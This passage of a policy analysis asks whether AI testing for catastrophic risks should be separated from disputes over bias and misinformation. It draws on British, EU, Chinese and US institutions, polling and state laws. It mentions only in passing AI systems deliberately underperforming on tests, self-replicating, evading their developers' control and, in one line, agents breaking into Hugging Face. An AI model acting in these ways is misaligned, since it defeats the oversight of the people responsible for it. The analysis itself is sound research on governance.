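| Crime | Cybercrime among the planned tests | A team working with the Home Office, including on fraud and child sexual abuse images |
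| Influence on users | Planned tests of manipulation and psychological effects | Studies of persuasion, voters and emotional dependence |
| Loss of control | Planned tests of deception and self-replication | Tests of self-replication and deliberate underperformance, and research on control |
| Bias and discrimination | Planned tests | Outside its stated focus |

Models became much more capable over the same period, which would have given any government a reason to spend more on testing them, so the funding does not show that the new name brought growth.

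AISI's research topics changed less than the announcement suggested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems, has a chapter on societal impacts. The chapter covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of AI agents in critical sectors, but not discrimination.

The institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters. Among chatbot users, 32% had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Researchers then ran an experiment comparing people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more accurate claims and fewer false ones, and the changes were almost the same size in each group. The institute was therefore still judging which political claims were true, although it had promised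 not to focus on freedom of speech.

In another survey, of 2,028 people, the institute found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. It also studied an online forum for users of companion chatbots. During one service outage, users posted there more than 30 times as often as usual, and many described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep.

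Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot's design causes such attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment. The effect peaked at a moderate setting, so testing only the most extreme version would have underestimated it.

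The institute has continued this kind of work. One reason AISI gives for setting up its Societal Resilience team is that chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm. In April 2026 it published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* also describes work on impersonation scams and social engineering. Britain thus removed one of the most disputed content harms from its institute's work but kept several others under the headings of crime, influence and resilience.

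### A new prime minister and a new department

The institute faced another political change in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister and broke up DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, and policy on online safety, misinformation and disinformation went to the culture department. The fact sheet lists no new department for DSIT's work on biased AI. These moves further separated testing for catastrophic risks from disputes over speech, but Burnham was reorganising the whole of government and gave no sign that this separation was his aim.

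By November, the institute was influencing the prime minister directly. Burnham read a parliamentary committee part of a letter from the institute, which warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The June 2026 US order on advanced models, by contrast, omitted loss of control.

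The British institute has now survived a change of governing party, a change of prime minister and the abolition of its parent department. Its mandate still included bias when the governing party changed, so it did not need a narrower mandate to survive that change. Meyer thought the government narrowed the mandate to bring Britain closer to the Trump administration. The timing supports this, since Britain had joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign an AI declaration in Paris, but Kyle did not give closer relations as a reason. If Meyer is right, the government was protecting its relations with a foreign ally, whose companies build most of the models the institute tests, rather than protecting the institute from voters or rivals at home.

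### How discrimination left the EU's compulsory list

The EU could not choose its subjects so freely, because its AI Act had already fixed them. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and could spread widely and harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Independent experts wrote it in 2024 and 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

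They published three drafts before the final text:

| Version | What happened to discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination was on the main list, with cyberattack, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale illegal discrimination stayed on the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The experts moved it to a list of additional risks that developers could consider |
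| Final code, July 2025 | Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights but need not treat discrimination as systemic |

The third draft provoked the most opposition. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, to object that the experts were making it voluntary to assess risks to rights and democracy after legislators had agreed to include those risks. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting process because it thought the code neglected people's right to reliable information.

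The Act's wording gives some support to both sides. Its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so leaving them entirely to developers would be hard to defend. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. Help with a pathogen fits that condition better, because weaker models cannot provide it.

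The final code is a compromise. Every developer that signs the safety chapter must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the developer must follow a set process:

1. List the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
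2. Use evidence about the model and similar models to decide which of these are systemic.
3. Analyse each systemic risk and compare it with criteria for what is acceptable.
4. Proceed with the model only if the risks are acceptable, after adding safeguards where necessary.

A developer can therefore conclude at the second step that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination and stop without testing for it, but it cannot do this for weapons or manipulation. Europe's compulsory list is also not limited to catastrophic risks, because harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had just removed from its Preparedness Framework, stayed on the list throughout.

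Dividing the code into chapters allowed Elon Musk's xAI to sign the one on safety and security without accepting those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. The chapters xAI rejected did not contain the bias rules, so its choice shows only that dividing a document can keep the support of a company that objects to part of it.

### Delay for the rights-based rules

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit, education and policing. These rules are the EU's main protection against discrimination by AI systems. Among other things, they require developers to check their data for bias. They were due to take effect in August 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the EU deferred them to December 2027 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

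The duties for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, had applied since August 2025. Tanner and colleagues note that the Act's transparency rules, which require that people be told when they are dealing with AI or its output, took effect on schedule in August 2026. So the rules against discrimination were delayed, while those on weapons and loss of control remained in force.

The less contested part lasted better, but this supports isolation less than it first appears to, because both parts belonged to one law and legislators delayed one without repealing the other. President Trump, by contrast, revoked the whole of President Biden's order. Mixing the two kinds of harm is more dangerous when one person can cancel the entire document than when a parliament must agree on amendments article by article.

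Practical reasons may also explain the delay better than a dispute over values. The high-risk rules affect thousands of employers, banks, public bodies and software firms, and the technical standards for complying with them were late. The duties on systemic risk affect a few large developers, who already had a finished code of practice. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules. They objected to cost and uncertainty, not to protection against discrimination as such.

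Some rights-based rules have lasted. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring, in which authorities or companies rank people by their behaviour and treat those ranked low worse, have applied since February 2025. These bans are shorter and simpler than the high-risk rules, and few European politicians defend the practices they prohibit. In Europe, whether a rule survived seems to have depended at least as much on how many organisations had to change their practices, and whether they knew how, as on the kind of harm it addressed.

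The delay still affects a two-track design. The code could treat discrimination as less urgent for general-purpose models partly because other parts of the Act would deal with it. When legislators then postponed those parts, the catastrophic-risk track continued while the other was delayed.

### China's single framework

China addresses catastrophic capabilities and politically contested harms together. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024, covers almost every kind of harm in one document. It warns of models that spread false or discriminatory content, of propaganda that interferes in a country's internal affairs, and of people who shut themselves off from opinions they don't share. It also warns that AI could help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that future systems might acquire resources,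 copy themselves and try to take control from humans.

The committee's second version, published in September 2025, gave loss of control more prominence and made preventing it one of the framework's guiding principles. The document still included political content, but this did not stop Chinese officials from paying more attention to catastrophic risk.

The two kinds of harm still carry different consequences in China, but the pattern is the reverse of the American one. Under binding rules from 2023, public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass an official review before launch. A February 2024 technical document from the same committee lists 31 content risks, starting with threats to the political system. Developers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse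 at least 95% of the questions it should not answer.

The governance framework, by contrast, is voluntary. It recommends precautions against loss of control but sets no capability threshold at which a developer must stop. A Chinese developer can fail a political test before launch but has no comparable threshold to meet for self-replication. An American developer may hold back a model because of its cyber capabilities, while only publishing its bias score.

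China offers little evidence on whether a mixed framework can survive political revision, because no opposition party can win power and rewrite it. The framework has lasted with political content in it because the Communist Party wants that content there. The framework does show that officials who care most about controlling speech may also worry about losing control of AI, and that a government can address both concerns in one document while enforcing only the provisions on one of them.

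### Agreement between rival states

China's controls on political content did not stop other governments from agreeing with it about catastrophic risk in general statements. China, the United States, Britain and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 summit. The declaration covered bias and privacy as well as cyberattack, biotechnology and loss of control, and each government could interpret the parts on values in its own way. A year later, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their opposing views on censorship did not prevent this narrow agreement.

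More specific commitments have been harder to agree on. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement agreeing to work on thresholds for severe risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The statement also covered innovation and inclusion, so it is unclear which part kept China from signing.

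Politically contested language caused more visible trouble among allies. China signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, which called for inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Meyer reports that many people thought its references to inclusion made an American signature impossible, given the administration's opposition to diversity programmes. The British government gave reporters different reasons, according to The Independent. It said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security. If Meyer's sources were right, a narrower text might have made it easier for the United States to sign, but it would not obviously have satisfied Britain.

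At the G7 meeting in June 2026, leaders of the United States, Japan, Canada and the largest European economies made commitments on children's safety. These included chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and coordinated action against AI-generated child sexual abuse images. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Governments with very different speech laws could therefore agree on a content harm that almost nobody defends.

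All 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva in July for the first session of its dialogue on AI governance. A 40-member scientific panel gave them a report that covered both security and human rights. The panel's chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend any policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. They tried to protect the panel's work by separating facts from policy decisions rather than catastrophic risks from other harms, so the panel could describe chatbots' effects on mental health without telling any government what to allow.

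The consultations before the meeting suggest another reason why agreement on catastrophic tests is slow. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with little access to advanced AI may care more about getting it than about bias or loss of control, and a narrower safety agreement would not provide that access.

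Rivalry between the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, is a further obstacle. At a conference in Shanghai that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The United States has formed its own partnerships on supply chains for chips and minerals, and sent only working-level officials to speak in Geneva. Each side could prefer institutions that it leads even if it had no objection to the other's rules on speech.

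In 2027 Britain will host the G20, which includes China and the United States. Burnham wants its members to agree on a compact covering human control of AI, transparency, independent verification and wider benefits. Beijing and London have both already put the goal of human control in writing. Verification would be harder because rival armed forces are reluctant to reveal what their models can do.

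## What voters of different parties support

The case for isolation assumes that voters of both parties want protection from catastrophe but disagree about content harms. Government actions cannot confirm this, because politicians may fight over subjects their voters agree on. American surveys from 2026 show strong agreement about catastrophic risk. They also show more agreement about content harms than the arguments in Washington suggest, although the level of agreement depends heavily on the harm and on how pollsters ask about it.

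### Support for catastrophic tests

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports support for safeguards against catastrophic AI risks by party. The institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June. In one question, respondents chose between two policies. One would require companies to add safeguards to their most advanced models, including protection against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. The other would leave AI unregulated by the government and hold users responsible for anything illegal. Overall, 78% preferred the safeguards and 8% preferred no regulation. The safeguards had the support of 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans.

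Voters took loss of control more seriously than some commentators do. In the same survey, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that the risk is serious and that Congress should act on it. That statement was easy to agree with because it mentioned no downside. On the harder question of whether government review of the most capable models should be compulsory or voluntary, 65% of respondents preferred compulsory and 22% voluntary. President Trump had signed an order for voluntary access about a week earlier.

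More Republicans than Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%). The word "security" may have appealed to Republicans, or Democrats may have been reluctant to give the work to the Trump administration. Support for authorising the federal AI testing office was almost equal, at 66% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats.

Wording can also hide disagreement. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported coordinating with allies on AI standards. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans chose acting independently.

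Polls from organisations that do not campaign on AI also found broad support for oversight. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), from the polling company Verasight, reports that 89% of 1,690 adults surveyed in June wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the government to be able to block a risky one. These figures are for all adults, but if Republicans are about a third of adults, at least about two-thirds of them must have supported independent review, even if everyone who did not was a Republican.

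*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a wider gap between the parties. In its nationally representative survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Respondents were judging the government's record, so a Republican who wanted safety tests could still answer that a Republican president had done enough.

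### Support for rules on content

Comparable figures on content harms come from separate surveys, so small differences between them mean little. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) reports a May survey of 1,000 adults, with extra respondents from minority groups. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that campaigns against discrimination, sponsored the survey. Napolitan News Service (2026) published a poll that month on disinformation, whether or not AI produces it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards by a 9-to-1 Margin* covers a poll of 2,000 voting-age Americans about chatbots and children. Inside Telecom's *Americans Overwhelmingly Demand AI Safeguards, Survey Shows* gives the results by respondents' 2024 vote.

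| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it (AI Policy Institute) | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Companies should have to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate (Voss) | 81% | 72% | 9 |
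| AI for hiring, housing and lending should pass through tests for racial and gender bias before use (Voss) | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| Worried that people use free speech to spread disinformation (Napolitan News Service) | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Worried about government efforts to restrict speech (Napolitan News Service) | 89% | 64% | 25 |
| Chatbots should not engage sexually with minors (Inside Telecom) | 93% of Harris voters | 96% of Trump voters | 3 |

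The parties differ more over testing for bias than over the off switch, but most Republicans still favour the testing. The question was about bias in decisions on jobs, loans and homes, where American law already prohibits discrimination. It did not cover how a chatbot should talk about race, or whether an image generator should add diversity to a historical scene. Respondents may also have understood "bias" in different ways, since the Biden and Trump orders use the word differently.

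The public seems to agree that misinformation is harmful but to distrust anyone who would judge what counts as misinformation. In the Napolitan poll, 63% of voters worried more about the federal government deciding what information to allow than about disinformation. Democrats worried more about government restrictions than Republicans did, although Republicans had complained about them the loudest in 2024. Pew Research Center's survey *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online content* likewise found that Democrats' support for government restrictions on false information had fallen since 2023. An official test for misinformation could therefore lose support from whichever party is out of power, even if both parties want less misinformation.

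Child safety divides the parties less than any other content harm in the table. The National Parents Union's *NPU POLL* (2026), a survey of 1,511 parents of public school students, also found that eight in ten, across party lines, wanted Congress to pass meaningful protections. The union lobbies for such laws, and it attacked a bill then before Congress when it announced the poll. But the family institute, which has different political allies, got a similar result, so the agreement is probably real.

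### Dangerous content, bias and ideals in one survey

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked the same people about dangerous content and about bias in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, which makes the answers easier to compare. They recruited 1,800 Americans in March 2024, with quotas for age, sex and party, and kept the 1,756 who passed an attention check. Another 1,800 people took part in Germany. Participants rated the importance of four features when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

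| Feature | US average | German average |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures that prevent illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouragement of positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans rated reducing bias only 0.11 points below protection from dangerous content, and their ratings for bias were slightly less spread out. This suggests that the public is no more divided over bias than over dangerous content. Americans rated promoting an aspirational view of society a full point below reducing bias.

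That drop may help explain the anger over Gemini's images of Black founding fathers. A developer corrects a distortion when it stops a model from assuming every doctor is a man, but when it changes the race of historical figures, it shows the world as it might prefer it to be. Many people could want the first and dislike the second, so a framework that calls both "fairness" could make a fairly popular aim look unpopular.

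Jungherr and Rauchfleisch then estimated the effect of party while controlling for ideology, gender, age, education, AI use and support for free speech. In the two countries combined, supporters of the Democrats or the German Greens rated all four features higher than other people did. The difference was similar for bias (0.21 points) and dangerous content (0.23). Among Americans alone, supporting the Democrats made a statistically clear difference only to ratings of the aspirational feature.

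Ideology mattered more for Americans' ratings of bias reduction, which fell by 0.11 with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale. By that estimate, a very liberal person who was average in other respects would rate it at about 5.8 and a very conservative one at about 5.2, both well above the midpoint of 4. Women rated it about half a point higher than men, a gap nearly as large as that between the ideological extremes. Americans who strongly supported free speech were no less keen on reducing bias than others. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a model's output as speech in the same way as a person's words.

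The survey is limited evidence of voters' views on government policy because respondents were choosing a product rather than a law. "Harmful content" could also mean hate speech as well as instructions for a weapon. The data predate Trump's return to office and his order against "woke AI", which may have led more voters to associate bias tests with one party.

### How opinion follows the party in power

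Voters disagree more about companies and governments than about risks. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia and Meta also had growing gaps in the same direction. Anthropic, first included in 2026, had a gap of one point, although the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

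Trust in regulators has moved in the same way. A Pew Research Center survey in June 2025 found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. But only 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate it effectively, compared with 54% of Republicans, according to Tech Brew (2025). More than half of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%.

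Voters who see a testing centre as the project of a president they oppose may distrust its findings about catastrophic risks such as pathogens, even if it has never tested for bias. Removing content harms would not prevent this distrust, but making the centre independent of the White House might, for example by giving its director a fixed term and publishing its methods.

AI is still less partisan than most subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In April, Fox News found voters almost evenly divided on which party would handle AI better, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans.

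### Disputes among politicians

Party leaders can fight over a policy without much encouragement from their voters, as they did over the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 68% of Republicans in a 2025 poll of 1,022 voters opposed stopping the states because it could weaken protection for children. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's use of technology, and the mention of children in its question probably raised the figure.

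The White House nevertheless opposed bills in Florida and Utah that would have required safeguards for minors, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *American Voters Support State-Level AI Regulation* (2026). Republicans govern both states, so the dispute was between leaders of the same party, over a harm that almost all of their voters wanted someone to address. Legislators' votes on such bills depend on donors, companies and colleagues as well as on their constituents' opinions.

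Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found little sign of a left-right divide over AI safety in other countries either. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

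1. Their purpose was either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation.
2. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules.
3. The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Safety was ahead in every country, though in China the lead was not statistically significant. People on the left and right made similar choices. Their choices depended instead on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was, and whether they expected it to affect them personally.

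However, Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about economic issues such as income equality and public ownership, so they could have missed a division over race, gender or speech. They also left "AI harms" undefined in the proposals, so one person could choose safety because of autonomous weapons and another because of biased policing. The study shows that safety is popular on both the economic left and right, but not which harms a safety law should cover.

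They also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation, but by a smaller margin than everyone else. Politicians and their advisers mostly come from such backgrounds, which may be one reason policy is less cautious than the public.

### Broad support and intense support

People who tell a pollster that AI needs an off switch may give the issue little further thought. Verasight found some evidence of this. When it asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. In 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed people in five countries and found that they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

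In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which risks would move people to act. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Having to choose stops people from rating every message as important.

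| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, with the most consistent scores across messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, and strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality and mental health | More often chosen as least persuasive |
| Existential risk | Lowest overall |

Of the two catastrophic themes, weapons appealed to some voters on the right, which is useful for tests that have to survive Republican governments, while extinction did poorly with almost every group. A low rank means only that people found other messages more moving, not that they rejected this one. In their experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did not find that talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test before Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so loss of control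 may seem less abstract now. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, and they measured what people said they would do, not what people did.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that concern about nearer harms could produce rules that also help with catastrophic ones. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for instance, might lead to compulsory testing before release, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that it might lead only to age limits. If a law required audits only of how chatbots treat children, those audits would not show whether a model could help make a pathogen.

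Even strong concern may not change how people vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in November's midterm elections. Most Republicans opposed having one built nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. No survey suggests that testing AI models for weapons capabilities matters as much to voters as data center construction near their homes.

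As long as few voters follow the subject closely, whether a testing programme lasts depends more on disputes among politicians than on what voters tell pollsters. A new government can end a programme that 80% of people like if hardly any of them will notice. Broad support still helps, because politicians gain little from openly attacking popular tests. But it does little to prevent a quiet budget cut or an unfilled post, which is how a testing centre is most likely to decline.

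The intensity of voters' support can also matter, and child safety has more intense support than tests for weapons or bias. Supporters of isolation could therefore separate tests for catastrophic capabilities from disputes over bias and misinformation without losing much public support. Separating them from child protection is riskier, because parents who would protest the repeal of a law that also protects children may not notice the repeal of a law that covers only pathogens.

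## Which coalitions have passed and defended AI laws

When many people support safety rules but few press for them, legislators have considerable freedom to decide which harms a law covers and whom they recruit to defend it. If separating catastrophic risks from contested harms helps, laws that cover only catastrophic risk should attract allies more easily and last longer than laws on discrimination. California and New York have passed catastrophic-risk laws, and Colorado passed one on discrimination. In 2026, six members of Congress published a draft of a much broader national act, then introduced its catastrophic-risk provisions as a separate bill.

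| Measure | Harms covered | Supporters | Opponents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | State senator Scott Wiener, AI safety groups, Anthropic | Technology and business associations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Assembly member Alex Bores, state senator Andrew Gounardes, AI safety groups | Technology investors and trade groups | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
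| Colorado's SB 205 | Discrimination in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Democratic legislators, consumer and labour groups | Technology companies, the US Justice Department | Replaced by a weaker law in May 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Catastrophic risk, fraud, effects on workers, government censorship | Three Republican and three Democratic representatives | Groups from industry, civil society and labour | Not law; the catastrophic-risk part became the FRONTIER Act, now under revision |

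Legislators have replaced only one of the three state laws, Colorado's, as supporters of isolation would predict. But the laws also differ in how much they require and how many companies they cover.

### What the state laws demand

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. These are the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, and more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does any of the following:

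1. Provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretence) if a human did it.
3. Evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that people can find in substantially similar form without a foundation model, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

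New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

SB 53 probably passed because it placed lighter duties on developers than Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. Both bills dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and similar disasters and left out bias and misinformation, so the narrow subject does not explain why SB 53 passed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and exposed them to lawsuits over unsafe models. OpenAI, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it regulated large models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their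 safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers, and businesses that used AI for important decisions, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and legislators later postponed it to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump singled it out in an executive order, arguing that it might force models to produce false results. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), xAI and the Justice Department sued, and Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

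Trump's complaint was about values, which fits the case for isolation. But Colorado's law applied to ordinary employers, banks and landlords as well as AI companies, while SB 53 applies to a handful of developers. As in the European Union, the number of organisations affected may have mattered as much as the subject of the laws.

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, would have put all these state laws at risk. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband. A later version would have lasted five years. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an estimate by Public Citizen, a consumer group, that this version would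 have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving vehicles.

The ban's opponents were unusually mixed. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors did not want their states to lose power. Parents' groups and child-safety campaigners were defending laws on chatbots and social media, and musicians were defending laws against AI imitations of their voices. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large conservative audience, opposed the ban, which he saw as a favour to big technology companies. AI safety groups opposed it too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument".

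Marsha Blackburn was the decisive senator. She is a Republican from Tennessee, which has a large music industry and a 2024 law that protects singers' voices from AI imitation. On 29 June, she and Cruz agreed on the five-year version. It exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and voices, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics warned that companies could use this condition to challenge the laws that the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying the provision could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

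She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed removing the ban from the bill. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, with the Republican Thom Tillis voting against.

The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban, because they had little reason to defend it once the deal had collapsed. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Winning over the first few Republicans was harder. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed four Republican votes, and Josh Hawley had already come out against the ban.

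Nobody has measured how much each group contributed, but the failed compromise gives some indication. Cruz offered exemptions for child safety and artists' rights but none for laws on catastrophic risk, which suggests he thought the first two were the objections he had to overcome. State officials' dislike of losing power also mattered, and might eventually have been enough to defeat the ban, but Blackburn cited children, artists and conservatives when she left the deal.

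California passed SB 53 less than three months later. A narrow law therefore benefited from a broad coalition, many of whose members were defending rules on what AI systems produce. The compromise might well have passed if AI safety groups had fought it alone.

### Which state laws Congress might override

Republicans tried again that autumn to pause state AI rules. President Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the pause, according to S&P Global (2025), which also cites a technology trade group's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion. House leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress, but gave up in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, failed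 twice because they offered no meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to override state law.

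Blackburn, meanwhile, wanted a broad federal law. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes her bill as the first legislative text for a federal AI framework, covering consumer safety, children, platforms' liability and intellectual property. The three main proposals that followed drew the line between state and federal power in different places:

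| Proposal | State laws it would override | State laws it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | General laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing models, for three years | Laws on using or deploying models |
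| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | General laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors |

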